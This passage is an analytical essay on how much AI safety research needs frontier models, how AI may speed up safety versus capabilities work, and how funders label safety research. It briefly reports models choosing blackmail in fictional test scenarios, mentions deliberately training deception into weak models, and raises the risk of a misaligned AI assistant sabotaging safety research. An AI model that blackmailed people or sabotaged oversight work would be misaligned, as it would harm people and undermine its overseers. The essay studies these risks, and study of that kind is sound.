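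The laboratory gains research time only if it reaches level 50 early without making level 80 arrive sooner. Keeping the model and the methods private, as Anthropic tried to do in 2022, would help, and so would a real slowdown after level 50.

Access may therefore be the better argument for building models. A safety team inside a leading laboratory can retrain a model and look inside it before anyone else can. Outsiders can do the same with open-weight models, but they have to wait for those models to catch up, which took 4 to 7 months in AISI's tests of cyber skills. Laboratories could shorten the wait by giving outside researchers deeper access to their existing models, without building another one.

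Critics can also reply that research which needs stronger models can wait until they exist, while researchers do other work. This works well if there is enough other work to do and the stronger models arrive long before the dangerous ones. If progress speeds up in between, however, there is less time for the postponed research. In the example above, doubling the pace after level 50 would cut the three years to eighteen months.

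Anthropic itself described a way to start safety research before more capable models exist. Researchers can deliberately train a dangerous trait, such as deception, into a model too weak to do much harm, and study how the trait develops. They still have to check whether the results hold in larger models.

### How much published research needed the frontier

An analysis that appeared on the discussion forum LessWrong in 2026 put the claim to a test. Its author collected 521 papers and posts on AI safety from 2019 to 2025, using three annual reviews of the field. A language model then scored how far each central result depended on access to frontier models:

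1. The result needed no experiments on AI models. One example is a set of mathematical definitions of reward hacking, where a system earns a high reward in a way its designers didn't want.
2. Models behind the frontier were enough. A 2024 paper on robustness, for instance, used Llama-2-7B and some older models.
3. Stronger models improved the work, but weaker ones had already shown the main result. A 2025 study of AI systems that blackmail people in fictional scenarios tested leading models, but the weaker DeepSeek-R1 also chose blackmail in 79% of the main trials.
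4. The result depended on a frontier model. The example is a 2024 method that taught OpenAI's o1 to reason about safety rules.

The language model scored 477 of the contributions and left the other 44 unscored because there was too little evidence to classify them. The author counted contributions that scored 1 or 2 as needing no frontier model.

| Contributions | No frontier model needed | Assisted by stronger models | Frontier-dependent |
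|---|---|---|---|
| All 477 | 64.4% | 32.9% | 2.7% |
| The 96 most cited per year | 44.8% | 47.9% | 7.3% |
| With an author at a frontier laboratory | 47.3% | 46.6% | 6.1% |
| With other known affiliations | 70.7% | 28.2% | 1.1% |

The 2.7% amounts to 13 contributions. If safety research generally had to happen at the frontier, there should be far more than that, especially from the laboratories with the best models. But stronger models often helped, and they helped more often in influential work. Reputation may explain part of that difference, since frontier laboratories contributed to 36% of the papers with known affiliations and 52% of the most cited ones, and papers from famous companies may attract citations for reasons unrelated to the models they used.

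The author checked the scoring by testing three versions of the instructions on 100 of the contributions, with one version written to favour Anthropic's view. The frontier-dependent share stayed between 0% and 5%, while the assisted share ranged from 30% to 40%. The author also scored ten papers by hand. Five scores matched the language model's and five differed by one step, with the model's score usually higher. None of the disagreements involved the top category. So the frontier-dependent share is probably small, while the assisted share is rough and may well be too high.

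The differences between subfields are large:

- All 43 papers on theory scored 1 or 2.
- In interpretability, 86.5% of 104 papers needed no frontier model.
- In evaluations and benchmarks, stronger models assisted 62.5% of the work.
- Control and monitoring, which covers ways to supervise AI systems that may be untrustworthy, had the highest frontier-dependent share, at 8.9%.

A very weak model can't realistically test a monitor. A funder could therefore accept Anthropic's argument that safety research needs more capable models in the case of control research, but reject it in the case of theory.

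What counts as a frontier model changes over time, though, which limits what the scores can show. A 2024 paper that used Llama-2-7B didn't need the best model of 2024, but it did need a language model built the year before. The share of work that needed no frontier model fell from 88.0% in 2019–2022 to 61.3% in 2023, around the time capable chat models arrived, and has hardly changed since. Those models probably made new kinds of research possible. The analysis is good evidence that safety researchers can usually work with models less capable than the best available, but not that they would have done just as well if capabilities had stopped improving in 2019.

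### What a publication record leaves out

Published papers undercount the safety research that needs more capable models, because researchers can't publish work they couldn't do. If researchers have 100 good ideas and 30 of them require models that don't exist yet, they can publish at most the other 70, and dependence on frontier models will look rare however important the 30 are. Anthropic's first reason concerned problems that may arise only in near-human-level systems, so papers written before such systems existed are weak evidence about it.

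The record also leaves out unpublished work inside the laboratories, where the author thinks the research most dependent on frontier models would be. And a count gives every contribution equal weight, even though one result that persuaded governments to stop a dangerous project could be worth more than hundreds of ordinary papers.

The scores don't measure cause and effect either. Saying that a result "needed" a frontier model is a claim about what would have happened without one, and here a language model made that judgement from the text of the paper. Comparing similar research teams with and without early access to new models would give much better evidence. The author concludes that a pause in frontier development probably wouldn't make most safety research impossible, but could slow down evaluations, scalable oversight and control.

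### Which research will AI speed up first?

Stronger models can also help safety research by doing some of it. This makes the need for capability more direct, because a more capable model does better research. But the same model can usually do capabilities research too.

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, a forecast from January 2026, tries to predict the order in which AI will make ten areas of research, five in safety and five in capabilities, ten times faster. The author rated each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, such as how clearly researchers can tell success from failure. An area's score is the weighted average of its ratings, and a higher score means that AI should speed the area up sooner.

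Capabilities research averaged 6.45 and safety research 5.21. Agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks, scored highest at 7.35, and alignment theory scored lowest at 4.04. The two groups overlapped, with tests for dangerous capabilities (5.93) and AI control (5.78) scoring above better pretraining methods (5.37).

The two factors with the most weight nearly cancel out. Capabilities researchers get much clearer feedback (7.5 compared with 3.4 for safety), because they can often just check whether a score went up. But a shortage of computing power holds them back more, so extra AI labour helps them less (4.5 compared with 8.1). Together these two factors account for only about a tenth of the gap between the averages. Most of the rest comes from safety research's greater need for original ideas, the risk that misaligned AI systems would sabotage it,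 and companies' weaker commercial incentives to automate it. If the computing factor had a little more than twice its weight, the two averages would be equal.

The forecast took about a week, and the marks combine the author's judgement with that of three chatbots, so the gap of 1.24 points is weak evidence. A commenter also expected long tasks to slow capabilities research, because improving an AI that can already do a week's work means testing it on week-long tasks, which takes a long time. The commenter thought many alignment experiments would still take minutes or hours. The author deferred to the commenter on this point but still thought feedback was the main reason to expect capabilities research to speed up first.

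### Faster progress at Anthropic

By November 2026 there was some evidence about how fast capabilities were advancing. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

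Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. The index covers well-specified tasks, where progress is easiest to measure. Outsiders can't check the rest of the case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

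Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must be speeding up researchers much more than twofold. Research requires computing power for experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, the speed of research grows with the square root of labour, so making it two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much labour. New ideas also get harder to find, which raises her rough estimate to ten times. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

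Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that Anthropic would have had good reason to expand its computing power for experiments at the same time. Allowing for this, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. Either way, progress in capabilities has probably become quite a lot faster, so researchers waiting for stronger models have less time between getting them and facing dangerous ones.

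Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that, during METR's investigation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. A slowdown helps safety research only if researchers can make good use of the extra time with models much like those they already have, and critics of the frontier argument have been saying roughly that they can.

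### When an AI research assistant is a differential gain

Suppose AI makes safety research *a* times as fast and capabilities research *b* times as fast. If dangerous AI arrives after a fixed amount of capability progress, the time left shrinks to 1/*b* of what it was. People then finish *a*/*b* times as much safety work before dangerous AI arrives as they would have otherwise. An AI research assistant is therefore a differential gain only if *a* is greater than *b*.

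Take a field that has ten years left and produces one unit of safety a year, or ten units in all:

| Safety research | Capabilities research | Years left | Safety work completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faster | No faster | 10 | 10 |
| 2 times as fast | 2 times as fast | 5 | 10 |
| 1.2 times as fast | 2 times as fast | 5 | 6 |
| 3 times as fast | 2 times as fast | 5 | 15 |

In the second row, safety researchers have become twice as productive but gained nothing relative to capabilities. Those whose work depends on calendar time have also lost five years. So *a* may need to be well above *b*.

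METR's figures give a rough idea of *b* at one company, but not of *a*, because METR measured progress in capabilities. One reason to hope that *a* is larger is that safety research may depend less on large experiments. In the model that Tadepalli uses, research speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45, so ten times as much labour makes research about 3.5 times as fast. If the exponent for labour in safety research were, say, 0.8, the same increase in labour would make it about 6.3 times as fast.

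But this assumes the assistant is equally good at both jobs. If nobody can tell whether an idea in alignment theory is right, an AI can produce a thousand such ideas without making much progress. A misaligned assistant might also sabotage safety research in particular, which would make the apparent value of *a* too high.

A tool's effect on differential progress depends on who will use it. A tool that speeds up safety research by 10% and capabilities research by 1% raises the total in the example from 10 units to about 10.9. If capabilities teams adopt it and get the same 10%, the total stays at 10. They are likely to adopt general software for running experiments. They seem less likely to adopt software for testing monitors or for planting bad behaviour in small models, though according to the January forecast, work on automating safety research could speed up capabilities as well.

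Laboratories have more direct ways to raise *a* relative to *b*. The forecast suggests that they reserve each new model for safety research for its first month. If a new model doubles the speed of research and the next one arrives six months later, safety researchers do what would have taken twelve months at the old speed, and capabilities researchers do what would have taken eleven. This raises the amount of safety work relative to capabilities work by about 9%, provided the laboratory's rivals don't use the month to overtake it.

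The forecast also suggests reserving a share of computing power for automated safety research. This could matter more as AI does more of the work, because computing power then runs the researchers as well as their experiments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories publish how they divide their computing power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives the company's own estimate for one week. If output rose in proportion to computing power, moving another 6% to safety would double safety research and slow everything else by only about 6%. The real gain would be smaller, but a laboratory that devotes so little computing power to safety can shift the balance toward it considerably while slowing other research only slightly.

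Outsiders can't yet confirm such figures. METR had planned to check how Anthropic split its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR reached a conclusion. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every computing job, label it as capabilities work or something else, and publish the totals. They think thorough audits could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. That would be accurate enough to detect a large cut in capabilities research, but probably not to verify a safety share as small as the one Anthropic reported.

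## How funders, catalogues and publishers sort research

A laboratory can't report how much of its computing power goes to safety until somebody decides which jobs count as safety research. Funders make the same decision when they read proposals, and so does anyone who wants to count the papers in the field. They could look for differential progress, but there are several simpler rules:

- Topic: the project belongs to a recognised area of safety research, such as interpretability or robustness.
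- Intent: the researchers are trying to reduce harm from AI.
- Authorship: the researchers work on a safety team or are well known for safety research.
- Absolute harm reduction: the project makes some harm from AI less likely or less severe.

These topic-based rules are much easier to apply than a before-and-after test on a fixed model. A reviewer can usually identify a paper's topic from its abstract, but the test needs a finished method, which doesn't exist yet when a funder reads the proposal.

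### Sorting by aim

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a version of the intent rule, in which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. That includes work on bias, privacy and misinformation as well as extinction. It leaves out some ethical work on AI, such as research on how technology could enable new forms of political representation, because that work has a different aim.

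They compare this broad definition with two narrower ones, one limiting the field to catastrophic harm from future systems and the other to the methods of safety engineering. They observe that many researchers would endorse the broad definition if asked but follow a narrower one in practice. (Philosophers call these the "manifest" and "operative" concepts.) A funder's published definition may likewise differ from the one its reviewers use.

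Harding and Kirk-Giannini want a definition that explains what the field's standard research has in common and that helps to reduce harm. They argue that the catastrophic definition does neither. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and its methods aren't specific to catastrophes. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from. The catastrophic definition also requires researchers to argue that their results will carry over to future systems. If two teams ran similar experiments, only the team that made this argument would count as doing safety research. The engineering definition excludes theoretical work, such as research on whether intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power.

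This is a good case against sorting papers by how they describe themselves. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini don't discuss capability side effects, which an intent rule handles badly. Under that rule, a training method that makes models slightly more honest and far better at everything else still counts as safety research if the team that invented it sincerely aimed to improve safety.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini would set priorities separately from deciding what counts as AI safety work, ranking projects by how much each can be expected to reduce harm. A project's rank then depends on which harms a funder counts. Suppose a method prevents 100 units of harm from biased decisions but adds 150 units of expected harm by bringing dangerous AI closer. A funder who counts only the bias will rank it highly, while one who counts all harms will reject it. Counting all harms amounts to using Christiano's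 net value, with S extended to harms of every kind. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that work on catastrophic harm won't deserve priority, so they would probably give such harm less weight relative to other harms than Hendrycks would.

### Sorting by subject

The Emerging Technology Observatory's Research Almanac tracks trends in AI research, including safety. The Observatory needed a definition that a computer could apply, and it defines safety research as work whose main subject is how to make AI systems do their intended jobs in the real world with "minimal adverse side effects".

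The definition usually covers robustness, explainability, alignment with human values, bias, and monitoring and control. It excludes most research on privacy-preserving machine learning, some of which Harding and Kirk-Giannini would include. It also excludes research agendas, and projects that use AI to improve safety in another field, such as crime prevention.

ETO also has rules that resemble the differential criterion. An article about making AI systems more accurate or efficient in general probably doesn't count as safety research, even though accuracy can contribute to robustness. An article is also less likely to count if it relies heavily on benchmark gains to show its value. But these rules concern an article's main subject and the evidence given for its value. The InstructGPT paper is mainly about getting models to do what people want, so it would probably qualify as alignment research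 however much it improved the product.

To apply the definition at scale, analysts first labelled a sample of articles by hand. ETO then assembled simple labelling rules, based on keywords and other clues such as publication year, and kept those whose labels were correct at least 74% of the time. It used these rules to label a larger set of articles, trained a classifier on the results, and ran the classifier on all the English-language AI articles in its collection.

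Keywords are a reasonable guide to what an article is about, but they don't show how it affects general capabilities. If the Almanac's count of safety articles doubled, researchers might have done twice as much safety work, or they might have started describing ordinary work in safety terms. ETO tells readers to treat its numbers as estimates and says its definition is deliberately broad. This approach seems fine for tracking a field, but it would be a mistake to use the same label to decide who gets safety funding.

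### The National Science Foundation's wording

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) came closer to the differential criterion with *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a call for proposals it ran with the grantmakers Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The call offered $20 million over two years, and NSF expected to make about nine grants a year of up to $1.5 million each.

NSF's call excluded proposals that would make systems safer "primarily as a downstream effect" of better results on standard performance metrics that don't measure safety. NSF gave accuracy on standard tasks as an example. The call would therefore have excluded a proposal to improve anomaly detection by building a better image classifier.

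The forum post *USD20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research* said the call excluded research with high capabilities externalities. A commenter objected that the wording excluded only work that makes a system safer by making it more competent on standard measures. The commenter thought the call might still allow work that improves a model's awareness of its own situation, or that produces insights more useful for capabilities than for safety.

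I think the commenter is right about the text.

 The exclusion depends on how a project improves safety, while an externality is whatever else the project does. Here is how four imaginary proposals would fare under NSF's call and under a rule that allows only near-zero externalities:

| Proposal | NSF's call | Near-zero rule |
|---|---|---|
| Raise a classifier's accuracy, which also improves anomaly detection | Excluded | Excluded |
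| Train a model to lie less, with a method that also improves its reasoning | Allowed | Excluded |
| Correct a model's overconfidence without changing its answers | Allowed | Allowed |
| Protect a model against deliberate attacks without changing its general ability | Excluded | Allowed |

NSF would have rejected the last proposal because the call also ruled out research on securing systems against adversaries. Hendrycks considers most adversarial robustness research a good source of projects with few side effects, so restricting topics can exclude work that does well on the differential criterion.

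Every proposal had to define safety in plain English, state the conditions under which the system would be safe, and include a plan for testing this. The requirements didn't include measuring the effect on general capabilities, so reviewers who wanted to apply a stricter rule would have had to guess at that effect.

When NSF announced $10.9 million in funding, the projects it described included Harvard research on mathematical assurances that generative AI won't stray from its intended behaviour, and Data-enabled Simplex, a system for autonomous machines that learn. Such guarantees seem unlikely to make a model much more intelligent, so both projects would probably pass the stricter rule too.

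### Other funders' calls

Several more recent calls are organised around topics or problems. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* directs applicants to a list of research areas, each with its own eligibility criteria. The UK's AI Security Institute set up a Challenge Fund with grants of up to £200,000 for work on four security challenges. According to Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*, Schmidt Sciences organised its 2026 programme around three aims, one of which is to explain and forecast misalignment in frontier systems. One criterion in Thinking Machines' *Safety Research Grants* is relevance, meaning how directly a proposal addresses important problems.

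A list of topics can still serve the differential criterion if the funder considered side effects when choosing the topics, but an applicant can't tell from the list whether the funder did.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* has a rationale closer to the idea of a default trajectory. The foundation expects market forces to solve some of the problems that arise when many AI agents interact, and wants to fund research on the rest. This is a sensible way to avoid funding safety improvements that would have happened anyway, but it doesn't deal with externalities, because research that companies wouldn't fund can still produce findings they all want.

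### One paper under every rule

In August 2025, a public argument about Anthropic's Fellows programme, which gives people funding and mentors for a research project, showed how far these rules can differ. Anthropic had planned the first cohort for March 2025 and described its projects as safety research. After an Anthropic researcher praised the results in a forum post, a reader complained that two of the cohort's six papers weren't primarily about AI safety.

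One of them, *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, found that models sometimes do worse when they reason for longer. It included a test related to self-preservation, but the reader pointed out that most of the paper was about other things. The other, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, is a better example of a dual-purpose paper. It describes a way to train a model on tasks without supplied answers. The method searches for a set of the model's own answers in which each is easy to predict from the others.

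The reader thought this was close to the most capability-improving research anyone could do, and noted that the abstract itself advertises better training for frontier models. The paper's evidence on safety came partly from TruthfulQA, which mostly tests knowledge of common misconceptions, and from Alpaca, a set of mostly harmless instructions. (One of them asks for a sudoku puzzle.)

Defenders classed the paper as scalable oversight. One commenter spelled out an argument for this, which goes roughly as follows:

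1. People can label easy tasks well, and training on these labels teaches a model to be helpful, honest and harmless.
2. That training isn't enough for hard tasks, and reliable labels for hard tasks cost too much.
3. Cheap, unreliable labels would bring out most of the model's ability on hard tasks, but would also teach it to exploit the labellers' mistakes.
4. The new method brings out the ability without those labels, so the model may carry over the good behaviour it learned on easy tasks.

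The commenter found this fairly plausible but thought two assumptions were questionable: that a model most naturally learns good behaviour from the easy tasks, and that the new method preserves it. The original critic had already pointed out that many sets of values are internally consistent, so a method that rewards consistency might not pass on the right ones. The critic added that if this counts as safety research, so might any method in which AI helps to train better AI.

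| Rule | Does the paper count as safety research? |
|---|---|
| Topic | Yes, if the reviewer accepts it as scalable oversight |
| ETO's definition | Probably not, if its main subject is better training in general |
| Intent | Yes, if the team wanted to prevent harm by supervising stronger models |
| Authorship | Yes, because it came from a safety programme |
| Higher safety score | Yes, on TruthfulQA |
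| NSF's exclusion | No, if the model is more truthful mainly because it answers better |
| Near-zero externalities | No |
| Net value | It depends on the oversight argument and the exchange rate |

Suppose the paper adds 4 units of capability. If the oversight argument works and the paper adds 6 units of safety, its net value is positive when X is below 1.5. If the argument fails and the paper adds only 0.5 units of safety, X has to be below 0.125. Two funders who agree about the danger of faster progress could still disagree about this paper because they judge the oversight argument differently.

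### How many stray projects are too many?

Another researcher didn't contest the critic's description of the papers. He thought it was a good ratio for about a sixth of projects to end up off-topic and another sixth to serve both purposes, because research often turns out differently than planned and a few successes account for most of its value. He also estimated that capabilities research gets about 30 times as much investment as safety research, and said he would feel differently during a ten-year pause on capabilities research.

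His estimate suggests that mislabelling does harm mainly by using up safety money. If the world spends 1 unit on safety and 30 on capabilities, and a sixth of the safety money actually goes to capabilities research, capabilities funding is only about 0.6% higher than it looks, but safety funding is 17% lower.

However, a good overall ratio doesn't justify each project. Suppose four of the six projects add 3 units of safety each with no side effects, the off-topic one adds nothing, and the dual-purpose one adds 2 units of safety and 4 of capability. With X at 1, the programme has a net value of 10, but it would be 12 without the dual-purpose project. The defence works best if nobody could have known in advance which projects would turn out badly. That's more plausible for the inverse scaling paper, which grew out of a long-running safety initiative, than for a paper whose purpose was to introduce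 a new training method.

Six papers are also too few to give a precise estimate. Even if they were a random sample of the programme's work, finding two doubtful ones would be compatible with a true share of doubtful papers anywhere from about 4% to 78%. The programme also trains researchers, and Anthropic reports that more than 35% of past fellows went on to work full-time on AI safety at the company. A fellow who writes an off-topic paper may do useful safety research later, which an assessment of the paper alone would miss.

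The critic still thought applicants should know what they might have to work on. That seems fair whatever the right ratio is.

### Does safetywashing have to be deliberate?

The argument then moved to whether this was safetywashing. The word comes from "greenwashing", a standard example of which is the hotel notice that asks guests to reuse their towels to help the environment. Reusing towels does save water, but people object because the hotel presents a cut in its laundry bill as a sacrifice for the planet. A safety technique that also improves the product raises the same suspicion, even if it works.

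People use the word "safetywashing" in at least three ways:

- Deliberate: a company knowingly gives a false impression of how safe its work is or how much it cares.
- Incentive-driven: money and reputation bend researchers' judgement, perhaps without their noticing.
- By result: capability progress passes for safety progress, whatever anyone intended.

The researcher who had defended the ratio thought that "safetywashing", in its public-relations sense, required intent, and compared "accidental safetywashing" to accidental first-degree murder. An opponent replied that most greenwashing involves no conscious scheming. He argued that outsiders should be as ready to suspect a safety team at a leading AI company as a "cigarette safety" team at a tobacco company, since billions of dollars are at stake in both cases.

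Another researcher, who knew several of the authors, took the word as an attack on their motives. He was confident that they cared about safety and thought error was a simpler explanation than corruption. The opponent answered that nobody had accused them of plotting, and that he meant work better explained by a company's incentives than by a straightforward concern about risk.

Published work doesn't settle whether "safetywashing" implies intent. Ren and colleagues write that people "misrepresent" capability improvements as safety advances, which suggests intent, but elsewhere they use "misconstrue", which doesn't. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) uses the term for ordinary scaling that looks like safety progress, without mentioning motives. Harding and Kirk-Giannini apply it to developers who could talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

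A funder deciding whether a project deserves more money mainly needs to know its result. The team's motives and incentives matter more when the funder is deciding whether to believe the team's next report. These are hard to judge from one paper, but a pattern can be informative. If a team makes ten independent borderline judgements and all ten favour its employer, bias is a better explanation than chance, because ten unbiased judgements would all favour the employer only about once in a thousand times.

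People may also use the word "safetywashing" against anyone whose approach to safety they dislike. Outsiders can check an accusation of greenwashing by measuring a company's carbon emissions, but accusations of safetywashing are harder to check because researchers don't agree on what would make AI safe. A team that works on biased chatbots because it considers extinction unlikely believes it is making AI safer and isn't pretending to do anything else, so "mislabelled" would often be a more accurate word for such work.

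### Three causes of mislabelling

Ren and colleagues name three ways capabilities research passes for safety research, each of which depends on a weakness in one of the simpler rules.

The weakness of sorting research by authorship has been called "safety by association". People tend to treat anything from a safety team or a famous safety researcher as relevant to safety, even if the same paper would look like ordinary capabilities research with different authors and a different introduction. A reviewer could partly guard against this by reading the methods and results before looking at the names.

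Public relations is another cause. Companies under pressure from the public or regulators can present a more capable model as a responsible one by reporting safety scores that rise with capability. This persuades people who look only at whether the score has gone up.

The third cause is grant applications. Researchers have a reason to describe their work in terms of safety when funders pay for safety work, and sorting by topic or stated intent makes this easy. In *How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications*, a grantmaker suspects that some applicants have told an AI agent to get money, and that the agent is trying to make an existing project look relevant to corrigibility. The grantmaker counts signs of AI-written text against an application, but regrets that this may hurt brilliant outsiders who don't know how to write a compelling one. The grantmaker spends the most effort on applications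 that could be either very promising or a trick.

Ren and colleagues also mention the "jangle fallacy", the mistake of thinking that two things differ because they have different names. It is easy to give an old capability a new name, and AI has made it easier to write a persuasive proposal around that name. Funders who rely on descriptions will probably find such renaming harder to spot than those who ask for measurements.

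### Doing research and sharing it

Even a funder who has classified a project correctly may not know whether the team should publish the results. Doing the research and sharing it have separate effects on safety and capability, so they need separate judgements. Here are two imaginary projects, with X at 3.5:

| Project | S and C from doing it | Net value of doing it | S and C added by sharing it | Net value of sharing it |
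|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tool for studying a model's inner workings | 2 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 6 and 2 | −1 |
| A monitor that requires training a stronger model to test it | 1 and 3 | −9.5 | 8 and 0.2 | 7.3 |

The team with the interpretability tool should build it and keep it private, because rivals would learn too much from it. The team with the monitor shouldn't start, since the total is −2.2 even if it shares everything. But if it has already trained the model, it should publish the monitor, because the damage from training has already happened and other laboratories could benefit from the protection.

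In 2023, interpretability researchers debated whether to publish their work, because some of them worried that a better understanding of neural networks would help people build stronger ones. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan concluded that there was no general answer. They suggested that researchers first show work with high potential to advance capabilities to a few trusted people, and publish work with low potential widely.

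This is more flexible than publishing everything or nothing, but someone has to predict how a finding will be used. Secrecy also has drawbacks for safety. Outsiders can't correct mistakes in a paper they haven't seen, and a safety technique that stays inside one laboratory protects only that laboratory's models. Sometimes a team can publish the part that helps with safety and leave out the rest, such as how it trained a model. That is much harder when the same step improves both safety and capabilities.

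Publication also matters for researchers' careers. During the fellowship dispute, one defender asked whether fellows who had spent months on a project should publish nothing because their findings had drifted away from safety. Withholding the paper would also have hidden its safety observations. A programme that expects some of its work to stay private needs another way to credit researchers, such as a confidential review that future employers can trust.

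Anthropic said it redacted METR's evidence because it could help other developers speed up, which is reasoning that follows the differential criterion. But governments and safety researchers need evidence of rapid progress, so the redactions also had a downside for safety. METR's staff did see the redacted material, which preserved some of its value.

The same redactions would also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets, so outsiders can't tell how much of the decision was about safety. An independent reviewer with access to the material could at least check whether publishing it would help a competitor and whether a less detailed version would be enough for everyone else.
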